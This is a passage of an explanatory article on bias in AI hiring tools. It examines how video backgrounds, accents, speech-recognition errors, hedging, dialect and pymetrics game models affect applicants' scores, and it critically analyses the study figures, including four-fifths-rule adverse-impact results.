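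Retorio conceded the finding, replying that the software considered such factors "just like in a normal job interview". The company's data may explain why. Drage and Mackereth quote the company as saying that its datasets represent "behaviors and perceptions" of people from diverse populations. If people think that someone in front of books looks conscientious, a model trained on their impressions will learn to rate candidates with books behind them as more conscientious.

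Retorio also said that it compared average trait scores across groups, such as men and women, and would adjust them if it found significant differences. That check could miss every effect in the table. If men and women are equally likely to have a bookshelf behind them, bookshelves won't change the gap between their average scores, and an effect on women who wear headscarves could disappear in the average for all women. In MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, co-founder Christoph Hohenberger called the product "an assisting tool" and "not an automatic filter". How much that protects candidates depends on whether recruiters have time to watch the low-scoring videos.

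Newer systems may not need hand-built facial features, because multimodal language models, which accept pictures or video as well as text, can judge a clip directly. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tested such models by having them predict the professional competence of people in videos. The predictions varied with gender, age and skin tone, and gender had the largest effect in open-source models. Larger models were not reliably more likely to refuse when they should avoid a biased judgment. A model with 7 billion parameters refused 54% of the time, while one with 72 billion refused 14% of the time.

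Other evidence is milder. In *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, showed significant racial bias in 3 of 19 choices between racially stereotyped jobs, each time in the direction of the stereotype. The models tested were general-purpose, not hiring products, and an employer's instructions could reduce or increase the bias. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) changes only the face in a real photo, which separates its effect from that of clothes and background. Auditors could use the same method on interview software.

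### What human raters make of backgrounds

People rate most recorded interviews, so an applicant's room could matter even when software doesn't score the visuals. Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues examined this in two studies in *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* (European Journal of Work and Organizational Psychology, 2026). In one, professional hiring managers rated mock interviews by 626 people recruited online, and in the other, trained raters scored 523 real applicants to competitive education programmes. The researchers coded each applicant's clothing, the tidiness of the room, technical problems and the background.

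Backgrounds that revealed a personal or legally protected status were very rare and unrelated to the ratings. Recording problems were also rare and only modestly related to the ratings. An earlier study, *Does Background Type and Blurring Affect Performance Ratings in Video Interviews?* (Scott and Roulin, 2024), also found that neither the type of background nor blurring it was linked to first impressions or final scores. Applicants who gave better answers did earn higher scores.

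Revealing backgrounds were rare, which limits what the 2026 result can establish. If 2% of the 523 applicants, about ten people, had one, their average rating would have to differ from everyone else's by about 0.6 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant, so the study could miss a moderate penalty. The result suggests that backgrounds rarely cause trouble, but it is much weaker evidence that a religious symbol on the wall would not harm an applicant who has one.

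Roulin and colleagues also compared standardised with unstandardised evaluation in the study of real applicants. Standardisation, which usually means that every rater applies the same criteria in the same way, reduced differences related to sex but not those related to other applicant characteristics. A common scoring sheet may therefore not remove every kind of bias, although some of the remaining differences could reflect real differences in the answers.

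These studies used human raters, so they don't show how software treats a background. Human raters know that they are supposed to judge the answer, and they can ignore what is behind the candidate. A model trained on video can be influenced by the background unless its developers remove it or train the model to disregard it. The BR test and these studies are therefore compatible. They also measured different things, since Retorio rated personality and Roulin's raters scored interview performance.

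### Which vendors still use the picture?

HireVue committed in 2021 to not using visual analysis in its hiring algorithms, though pauses and tone of voice were still small factors then. The commercial tool in Avery and colleagues' experiment and micro1's AI interviewer don't score the visuals either. However, micro1 also supplies a proctoring score, and proctoring software often uses the camera. Sapia.ai promotes anonymous text interviews instead, and argues in *Interview Bias*, updated in October 2025, that visuals can bias interviewers even in structured interviews.

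Retorio, which now also sells staff training, describes clients who "collect and analyze video applications" to pre-screen candidates. It is unclear from that phrase whether the face still affects the score. Another vendor, myInterview, claimed to concentrate only on what candidates said, but material that Drage and Mackereth examined in 2022 advertised algorithms that "interpret body language". Marketing copy is therefore a poor guide to what a model uses.

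The Resume.org poll suggests that visual analysis is more common than the best-known vendors' statements imply, but its respondents may not know what their employers' software does. Research on video scoring also continues. *E-AVI*, a multimodal assessment method, was published in September 2026. In the EU, such products must now comply with a ban on inferring emotions at work.

### Why the words still reveal the group

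Switching off the video stops glasses, lighting and bookshelves from affecting the score, but an applicant's words can still reveal their gender. Booth and colleagues' models distinguished men from women almost as well from their words as from their faces and movements.

Some phrases reveal a candidate's group outright, such as a mention of maternity leave, a women's college or volunteering at a mosque. Most of the information is spread across many words that are each weak evidence. Suppose ten words in an answer are each 1.2 times as common among women as among men, and that they occur independently. Starting from even odds, the speaker is then $1.2^{10}$, or about six, times as likely to be a woman as a man.

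This information affects the score only if the model has learned to give weight to the words that reveal it. Drage and Mackereth recount, for example, that Amazon abandoned a recruitment engine after the software picked up proxies for gender in CVs and used them against women.

Drage and Mackereth argue more broadly that race and gender are systems of power, not attributes a developer can strip out of the data. They studied the marketing of Retorio, myInterview and HireVue, not the software's scores, so they don't show how large any bias is. But they are right that a candidate's history shapes what she has to talk about, and a model that learns from her examples also learns something about that history. Deleting a word like "nursing" because it may hint at gender can also remove evidence of the experience the job requires.

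Even when software scores only the transcript, recruiters still see the candidate if the recording is shown next to the score. An employer that wants to keep appearance out of the decision has to hide the video from the people deciding, at least until they have rated the answers.

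## Do accent, dialect or way of speaking change the score?

An applicant's speech can affect her score in three ways, even with the camera off. Speech recognition may get more words wrong for people with some accents, so the software grades an inaccurate transcript. A grader may favour certain ways of wording an answer, even if the transcript is perfect. Some newer models process the recording itself, so the sound of a voice can change the result even when the words are identical. Researchers have studied the first two with mock interviews, but most of the evidence on the third comes from general tests that have little to do with hiring.

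### How often speech recognition gets words wrong

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the software replaced with others, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words the person spoke. In a 200-word interview answer, a 5% rate means about 10 errors, and a 20% rate means about 40.

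The word error rate counts every word equally, so it is only a rough guide to how much transcription errors change an answer's meaning. If an applicant says "I didn't miss the deadline" and the transcript reads "I did miss the deadline", one word in five is wrong and the answer now means the opposite. Leaving out "the" would also give an error rate of 20%, but the meaning would stay the same.

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on Black and White speakers in the US. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on how users experience such errors, cites other work in which speech recognition systems performed worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

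More recent measurements give lower rates, though for different speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four companies' speech recognition systems on recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the US. The Yakama are a Native American people from that region.

| System | Caucasian American | African American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
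| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

Amazon's worst result, 13%, is better than any other system's best. So the vendor's choice of speech recogniser can matter more to an applicant than her group does, and she usually can't find out which one the vendor uses.

Newer speech recognisers have not consistently narrowed these gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used in their own evaluations. In each set, it compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British English, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English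 to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and in one of those it was wider again with the newest models.

These figures overstate the problem for a typical non-native speaker because the researchers picked the accent with the worst results each time. But most of the recordings were of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than an interview answer. Among some of the latest systems, the gap was about 10 points for simple scripted sentences and 20 points for unscripted speech.

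Updating the speech recogniser is another risk. On one set of recordings, a model from Meta made 65 more errors per 100 words than an earlier model from OpenAI for people with a Nkore accent (Nkore is a Ugandan language). The changes for mainstream American English were much smaller. A vendor that switches to a new recogniser could therefore make some applicants' transcripts less accurate without seeing any problem in its usual tests. Metzger and colleagues found that accent diversity was considered in only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports.

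Figures from a company that assesses job applicants fall in a similar range. The company was part of Sheard's research on hiring AI in Australia, described in a news report in the AI Incident Database. It put its average error rate below 10% for English speakers in the US and between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers from other countries, with the highest rate for speakers from China. In a 200-word answer, that is fewer than 20 errors for the average US speaker and about 44 for the average speaker from China. Only 6% of the company's applicant training data came from Australia or New Zealand.

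A speech recogniser can also misidentify the language being spoken. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, identified Midwestern American speech as English every time, but Malaysian-accented English only 61.4% of the time. Such a mistake could ruin the transcript of a whole answer. Employers can avoid it by setting the language in advance.

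Accent gaps are harder to fix, but developers can narrow them by training on speech with those accents. *TRIDENT* cites work on Jamaican Patois, which differs from standard English far more than most accents do. A large version of Whisper had an error rate of 89%, compared with 30% for a smaller version given extra training on Patois recordings.

### Do the errors reach the score?

The best test of whether transcription errors lead to biased hiring found that they largely did not, although Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) warns that they can. In *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection* (2024), Hickman, Langer and colleagues ran this test on two samples of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people. They transcribed each interview five ways, once by a person and four times by speech recognition, then trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript.

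The commercial speech recognisers were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons by race, sex and whether English was the speaker's first language. But the scores showed no meaningful measurement bias. The models' scores followed the human ratings about equally well in each group, and the gaps between groups' average scores were about the same as in the human ratings.

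Suppose, for example, that 20 of the 200 words in an answer raise its score, that errors are equally likely on every word, and that the number of score-raising words has a standard deviation of 10 across applicants. At the average error rates in the Pacific Northwest recordings, a Caucasian American applicant would lose three of these words and an African American applicant would lose four, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. If 10% of Caucasian American applicants passed, about 8.4% of African American applicants would, an impact ratio of 0.84.

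If the error rates were 5% and 20%, the difference would be three words, or 0.3 standard deviations, and the impact ratio would be 0.57. So the mock-interview result is reassuring about moderate gaps in transcription, but it is weaker evidence about the accents that speech recognition handles worst. A group average can also hide a few people whose transcripts are nearly useless.

The study tested the older scoring design, in which a model learns from human ratings. Training on error-filled transcripts may have helped, since a model can learn to give little weight to words that the recogniser often gets wrong. A large language model that grades transcripts against a rubric hasn't been trained on one particular recogniser's mistakes. It might work out the intended word from the context, or it might treat a garbled sentence as a sign of confused thinking. I expect the first is more common in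 good models, but Hickman and colleagues' results don't show which happens.

People seem to rate speakers lower when the transcript of their speech contains errors. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 Americans one-minute clips from talks by Indian entrepreneurs. An AI voice tool gave each speaker an American or an Indian accent, and the subtitles were either accurate or full of errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, the errors lowered ratings of the speaker from 3.88 to 3.43 with the American accent and from 3.98 to 3.48 with the Indian one.

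Viewers penalised speakers with either accent about equally for the same subtitle errors, so any disadvantage would come from some accents being transcribed less accurately. These were talks, not interviews, and the subtitles were unusually bad because the researchers based them on the least accurate of seven services, which had an average error rate of 31%. Still, a recruiter who skims an automatic transcript is in a similar position.

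Some applicants try to prevent the errors by changing how they speak. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of job seekers' experiences with AI interviewers, one participant described masking an accent as stressful in itself. The effort may also leave applicants with less attention for their answers.

### Interview transcripts from India and the United Kingdom

Even a perfect transcript preserves a person's vocabulary, grammar and way of telling a story. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (*Invisible Filters*, 2025) examined whether language models score these differently across countries. They recruited 100 people in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland to record answers to five questions from a general first-round interview. Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts.

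Whisper transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on four attributes. The researchers instructed the models to act as a recruiter and not to speculate about the candidate's background.

The Indian transcripts scored lower, with medians from 2 to 2.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK transcripts. The paper's test statistics also imply how often a randomly chosen UK transcript would outscore a randomly chosen Indian one, counting ties as half, so 50% would mean no gap. The last column gives the UK group's remaining lead, in points, after a regression adjusted for wording features such as sentence length and vocabulary.

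| Attribute | UK ahead, GPT-4o | UK ahead, Gemini | UK lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% | 0.83 |

Only the Gemini gap in self-promotion was not statistically significant. The others are large enough to remove many Indian applicants from a shortlist.

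Rao and colleagues suggest that the models favour Western ways of speaking. Part of their explanation is that the models mark down long sentences, which they describe as common in Indian academic English. Their own regression doesn't support this part. It includes both the average sentence length $L$ and a readability score, the Flesch Reading Ease, which itself depends on sentence length:

$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,L - 84.6\,W$$

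where $W$ is the average number of syllables per word. For hireability, the regression gives a coefficient of −0.014 on $L$ and −0.016 on FRE. Substituting the formula gives

$$-0.014\,L - 0.016\,\text{FRE} = 0.002\,L + 1.35\,W + \text{constant}$$

The two effects of sentence length cancel almost exactly, and the same happens for the other three attributes, leaving a preference for longer words. Speakers don't pronounce full stops, so Whisper's punctuation partly determines how long a "sentence" is. The UK lead in the table's last column is the part these features don't explain.

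The study can't rule out that the UK answers were simply better. All the Indian participants were university students aged 18 to 23. Of the 100 UK participants, 64 were also students, but half were 30 or older. Older people have more work experience, which would help most with storytelling, where the gap was largest. The UK participants also spoke English as a first language. No human recruiters rated the transcripts, so the models' scores can't be compared with human ones.

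The study found a difference in average scores, which is not enough to establish measurement bias. Having recruiters from both countries rate the same transcripts would help to show whether the scoring is biased. Another test would be to rewrite the Indian answers in British phrasing, keep their content, and check whether the scores rise. Transcription errors may also have contributed to the difference. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors involved names, which they had replaced anyway, but they acknowledge that subtler errors could remain.

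The researchers also ran a counterfactual test within the Indian sample, giving each of 50 transcripts eight different names that signalled a man or a woman, North or South India, and an upper or lower caste. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Region and caste made no significant difference. Gender had small effects on hireability and positive impression, with p-values of about 0.03, but these were no longer significant in follow-up comparisons. Across twelve such tests, one or two results like that could easily occur by chance.

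This is modestly good news about names, at least for one model that had been told to ignore identity. But the test can't explain the score gap between the countries, because the researchers never put a British name on an Indian transcript or an Indian name on a British one. The models had also scored the Indian transcripts lower even without names.

### Hedging, dialect and grammar

A cleaner way to isolate wording is to keep the content of an answer fixed. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote two versions of answers to 100 interview questions. One used hedges such as "I think" and "it seems", and the other made the same points without them. Seven language models rated the answers on a five-point rubric. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, so hedging cost about 20% of the score. (The paper's headline figure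 of 25.6% appears to divide by the lower score instead.)

The models' written comments changed too. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of 11 confident interviews and in none of 11 hedged ones. Several methods for reducing the bias helped on average, but in some models the preference persisted or grew stronger.

These were written answers in simulated software-engineering interviews, and the models were smaller than the best commercial ones. Part of the gap may also not be bias, since "I think this will work" can convey less certainty than "this will work", and an employer may care about that. The researchers argue that hedging is often a habit of politeness or upbringing and a poor guide to competence.

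They present hedging as a marker of gender, but men and women differ only slightly in how much they hedge. In one study of job interviews that they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, a difference of about a third of one hedge in a 200-word answer. If ten extra hedges produced the whole 0.67-point loss, and each lowered the score equally, the average woman would lose only about 0.02 points more than the average man. The penalty matters much more for individuals who hedge heavily, and for people from any culture where heavy hedging is common. In Rao and colleagues' more natural interview answers, the amount of hedging had no significant effect on scores.

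Dialect includes grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation, so unlike accent, it can still appear in a transcript. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how models judge tweets in African American English and in standard American English. The models rated the writers of the African American English tweets less favourably, and the bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect or when a model compared two texts directly. The effect of direct comparison could matter for hiring tools that rank applicants against one another, but tweets are much more informal than interview answers, and applicants often change their style for an interview.

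Some systems explicitly score how a person speaks. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) describes a system that graded "soft skills" on the Common European Framework of Reference, a scale for language learners. The top level was labelled "Near-Native" in the prompt, and the criteria included fluency, vocabulary and grammar, along with reasoning and engagement with the topic. Second-language speakers will tend to score lower on such a scale even if the software applies it perfectly. That may be justified for a job in telephone support, but an employer might find it hard to show that near-native grammar predicts performance in a warehouse or programming job. A recruiter who sees only a low "soft skills" score may also not realise that it measures English.

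### Models that process the recording itself

A system that transcribes an answer and then grades the text discards the sound of the voice. Audio language models process the recording directly, which might avoid some transcription errors but also lets the voice influence the score. In a case study in *The Model Hears You* (2025), a model decided from an interview clip whether an employee should be promoted. Its decisions changed with the voice even though the words were identical, and there were signs that it favoured male-sounding voices. The case study used a single prompt, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

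Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *VIBE*. They gave 12 audio models recordings of real people and set them five tasks, such as suggesting hobbies or writing a story for the speaker. In the task closest to hiring, the model played a senior HR manager and assessed a candidate's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and appropriate pay. Another model sorted the free-text responses into categories, and the researchers compared how often each group of speakers got each label.

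Their measure runs from 0, when the groups receive the same mix of labels, to 100, when they have no labels in common. With two groups, it is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left| P_{\text{men}}(v) - P_{\text{women}}(v) \right|$$

where $P_{\text{men}}(v)$ is the share of men's responses with label $v$. Suppose a model called 50% of men and 43% of women "mid-level", and the rest "junior". The measure would be 7, which is about what the most biased model scored for gender on candidate review. The table shows averages over the 12 models.

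| Task | Difference by gender | Difference by accent |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Profiling a shopper | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Every model showed significant differences on several tasks, but the differences were smallest on average in candidate review. On that task, five of the 12 models treated men and women significantly differently, and only one treated accents significantly differently. On a second set of accented recordings, with fewer speakers but many more sentences from each, seven models treated accents significantly differently, though the differences were still small.

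These low numbers are weak evidence that the models treat accents equally. In the main accent comparison, all 406 speakers read the same paragraph, which asks someone to fetch snow peas, blue cheese and other items from a store and gives no basis for judging professional competence. Lin and colleagues note that most models responded with medium competence and average pay for everyone, and four of them scored exactly 0 for accent. A model that gives every candidate the same rating is unbiased by this measure but useless to an employer. A hiring prompt that demanded finer distinctions might reveal differences that this one didn't. The measure also doesn't show which group received the better labels.

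Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, instead studied the quality of the help that audio models give. They used voice cloning to record the same 40 questions in six English accents, with a male and a female voice for each, and made a second version of each recording with hesitations. Three models answered all 960 recordings, producing 2,880 responses. Another language model rated the responses without knowing whose voice had prompted them.

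On average, accent made no significant difference to these ratings. In direct comparisons, however, responses to Eastern European-accented speech were judged less helpful than the other response 192 times and more helpful 142 times. Responses to women with that accent had the lowest average rating, 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for women with a southern British accent. The responses were equally polite, but the weaker ones tended to be shorter and more generic. Eighteen human raters also preferred the responses to American voices over those to Eastern European and Chinese voices.

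The study used only one male and one female voice per accent, so the researchers can't tell whether the models reacted to the accent, to something else about those speakers, or to flaws in the cloning. The cloned accents may also have been weak. Two of the three models transcribed all six accents about equally well, with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%, a far smaller spread than Metzger and colleagues found in recordings of real people. When asked to name the accent, the models answered "mainstream US English" 95% of the time.

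The study is about advice rather than hiring, but an AI interviewer that works directly from audio also has to respond to what each applicant says. If it asks vaguer follow-up questions when it hears certain voices, it could harm those applicants in the same way as giving easier questions to applicants who start hesitantly. Checking only the grading would miss this.

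## Do assessment games treat groups alike?

Hiring games give the software a record of how someone played, with no name, face or speech, so a candidate's voice or choice of words can't affect the score as it can in an interview. The evidence on whether this produces equal results comes mostly from pymetrics, because the company gave Bommasani and colleagues its data. The company's models met the four-fifths rule when the researchers pooled all jobs, but many failed it for individual jobs.

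### How pymetrics builds a model

Twelve of the games are the same for every job. In one, players pop balloons, which is meant to reveal their tolerance for risk. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues mention in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that employers can add four newer games that test numerical and logical reasoning.

To build a model for a job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that job play its games. It then trains a classifier to tell these employees apart from random people in its database of past players. An applicant's score reflects how closely her play resembles the employees'. Because pymetrics reuses her play data for 330 days, one distracted session can count against her at several employers. The study found that more people failed every application they made than chance would predict.

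The employer influences the model mainly by choosing which employees play. The model compares them with past players in general, not with bad employees in the same job, so it learns whatever sets the group apart. That could include useful traits but also anything else they share, such as a similar education. Fifty people is also a small sample for a model that can use 64 measurements of play, so some of the patterns may reflect chance in who took part.

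*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics tries to prevent gaps between groups. The model never receives anyone's race or sex, but the company tests it on a separate set of past players who reported theirs, usually more than 10,000 people, with equal numbers from each group. A data scientist searches for the combination of measurements that best identifies the employees while keeping the impact ratios at 0.8 or above. If no combination does both, the company may work with the employer to choose different employees, and it doesn't deploy a model that fails.

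Testing the whole model is sensible because differences too small to notice in one measurement can add up. Suppose a score is the sum of ten unrelated measurements, and the average Black player is 0.1 standard deviations below the average White player on each. The groups' average totals differ by 10 × 0.1 / √10, or about 0.32 standard deviations. If half the White players pass, about 38% of Black players do, and the ratio of their pass rates is about 0.75.

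### Results for each job

In the pooled data, which cover 156 employers and 1,746 positions, the ratio was lowest for Black applicants, at 0.90. It was 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants. Bommasani and colleagues then repeated the calculation for each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, looking for positions with both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap.

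| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The percentages in the fourth column are shares of the positions tested for that group. Many of the 1,746 positions had too little data to test.

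The last column is easy to misread. The 25.87% for Black applicants is a share of applications, not of people, and the software recommended many of those applicants. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, a Fortune article, wrongly describes "over 25% of Black applicants" as affected by bias. A better measure of the harm is how many more applications the software would have recommended if each group had matched the most successful group at the same position. That number is 11,513 for Black applicants, or 7.45% of all their applications, and 29,320 for Asian applicants, or 3.75%.

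The gaps at the affected positions were large. Dividing 11,513 by the 39,986 applications that Black people made there gives a difference of 29 percentage points, which is the gap there would be if, for example, 60% of the most successful group and 31% of Black applicants passed. For Asian applicants the difference was 25 points. These figures are probably a little too high, because chance helps determine which positions cross the threshold and which group has the highest pass rate.

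About 19 of the 82 affected positions account for 80% of the Black applications involved. Adding the 11,513 missing recommendations would raise the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, above the White rate. The gaps at these 82 positions are therefore large enough to account for the whole pooled difference.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that limits them to an expected 5% of the positions flagged, or about four of the 82. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6% of those tested) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figure may matter as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate one employer at a time.

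The researchers found little adverse impact by sex alone, with only 17 positions showing it against women and one against men. The results are worse for some combinations of race and sex. Of the applications from Black women, 43.84% went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with 35.43% for Black men. Part of the increase from combining race and sex is mechanical, because each group's rate is compared with the highest group's rate, which tends to be further from the rest when there are more groups.

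### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor's software screens people for two jobs, X and Y.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 60 of 100 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job Y | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 180 of 500 (36%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 1.06 |

Black applicants have a slightly higher pooled pass rate than White applicants, although they do worse in job X and no better in job Y. This happens because most Black applicants apply for job X, where more people pass, while most White applicants apply for job Y. The pooled rates therefore reflect both which jobs people apply for and how the software treats them. The gap in job X is statistically significant, with a z of about 3.6 against the usual threshold of 1.96.

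Pooling can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI, a research institute, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Such reversals are probably less common in the pymetrics data than the example implies. If the software had strongly favoured Black applicants for many jobs, it would have had an adverse impact on White applicants in those jobs, but it did so at only four positions. The simpler explanation for the hidden gaps is that pooling averages positions with large gaps together with a much larger number where the gaps are small.

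Averages by occupation can also hide adverse impact in individual positions. In computer and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 16.7% of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had averages below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on just 8 and 10 positions respectively.

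Looking at each job separately makes a gap harder to confirm, because the numbers are smaller. If job X had only 30 Black applicants and 12 of them passed, the pass rates would still be 60% and 40%, but z would fall to about 1.93, and the position would not count as having adverse impact. A position that the study didn't identify as having adverse impact may therefore still have a serious gap.

### What the vendor and its auditors had checked

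Researchers at pymetrics had already published an analysis of 60 models that the company built for 26 employers. The models had assessed about 400,000 candidates. The researchers calculated a Black/White ratio for each model with enough Black candidates and reported an average of 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. They concluded that models built to limit disparate impact do so in practice.

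But their own figures suggest that some models did not. If the ratios followed a bell curve, an average of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would put about 10% of the models below 0.8. That is close to the 10.62% that Bommasani and colleagues found, although the two calculations use different comparison groups. Some low ratios in the vendor's data could also be due to chance.

The vendor's researchers have a stronger argument when they compare the games with older tests. On traditional cognitive ability tests, the average Black candidate has scored about one standard deviation below the average White candidate. If half of White candidates pass such a test, about 16% of Black candidates do, a ratio of 0.32. Replacing the games with a cognitive test would probably increase adverse impact, though replacing them with some other method might reduce it.

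An outside audit also supported the vendor. In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University examined pymetrics' source code, seven completed models and the data behind one of them. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the team delivered its findings. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, but according to the paper, they did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

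Wilson and colleagues tried to get the software to accept a biased model by giving it manipulated employee data. The software either could not produce a model that passed or found one that met the four-fifths rule. They also checked the effect of skipped games, since some racial groups skipped more than others. When measurements are missing, pymetrics fills in the median for all players, and using more sophisticated methods did not substantially change the impact ratios.

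The auditors said that pymetrics had passed, but they tested a narrow claim. They confirmed that the software performed the check the company described, and that the resulting models met the four-fifths rule on the company's test data. By agreement, they did not question the choice of that rule, nor did they test combinations of race and sex. They also didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, how models customised for particular clients behaved, or the company's later checks on real applicants. Their result is therefore compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues found.

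Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the newer study, told Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. She thinks employers tend to take an audit's result at face value when they buy a tool.

### Why a model can pass the test and then fail

The people who apply for a job may differ from the people in the test data. pymetrics matches its test group to the job by language, device (phone or computer) and sometimes region, but it draws the group from applicants for all kinds of jobs. Wilson and colleagues could not directly check whether the group resembled the applicants for any particular job.

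Small differences between the applicants and the test group are enough to cause a failure. Suppose the two racial groups have the same average score in the test data and the pass mark is the median, so half of each group passes and the ratio of their pass rates is 1.0. A bank then advertises a finance job. The White applicants score on average 0.2 standard deviations above the test group's average, perhaps because many have done similar work, and the Black applicants score 0.2 below it. About 58% of the White applicants and 42% of the Black applicants pass, a ratio of 0.73, even though the same model would still pass the original test.

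Many models may also have started closer to the limit than that, because the company looks for the most accurate model that meets the rule, and a ratio of 0.81 is enough. The search also makes models look somewhat fairer than they are, since trying many combinations of measurements on the same test group favours those that look fair partly by luck. With about 2,000 people from each racial group, chance typically moves a ratio near 0.8 by about 0.03. This is too small to explain gaps of 29 percentage points, but it could push a borderline model below 0.8 with real applicants.

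The 1,746 positions used 555 models, so each model served about three positions on average. A model that treats groups similarly among applicants for one position may not do so for another, even though its code and test results are the same.

The pass mark can also matter. pymetrics tests each final model with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles, but clients can choose their own. In the one case the auditors studied in detail, the model met the four-fifths rule with cut-offs up to about the 80th percentile. An employer that passes only the top 10% is outside the range the company promises to check. Bommasani and colleagues used the standard 0.5 cut-off, so a high pass mark doesn't explain their results, and gaps may be larger at more selective employers.

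pymetrics did plan for such failures. According to Wilson and colleagues, the company said it tested deployed models again on real applicants, then withdrew and replaced any that no longer met the rule. It may have replaced some of the models behind the 82 positions, since the data span four years and the study doesn't report how long each gap lasted. But these checks can cover only applicants who reported their race.

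Bana says the study contains no causal evidence about why the gaps arose, but she offers two plausible explanations. She guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In the balloon game, for example, someone living in poverty may have good reasons to avoid risk that have nothing to do with how well they would do a job. She also suspects that many employers' existing staff, whom the models learn to recognise, were not very diverse. Testing these explanations would require comparing the gameplay of employees and applicants by group, then checking which measurements produced the gap.

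### What the data leave out

Because most applicants did not report their race, Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the problem. They could not count affected people whose race was unknown, and they had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported it. The results probably do understate the number of people affected. It is less clear that they understate the size of the gaps, because the people who reported their race were not typical. Their combined recommendation rate was about 55%, compared with 58.2% for all applications. If the overall figure weights every application equally, the rate for everyone else was about 60%. Some of this difference may come from which employers collected the information.

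The study also applies an American standard to a worldwide set of applicants. Of those whose country is known, only about 35% lived in the United States, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule may have no legal force for many of the positions, and a category such as "Asian" can mean very different things in Mumbai and New York. The gaps still help show how the software treated people, but the figures aren't a count of violations of US law.

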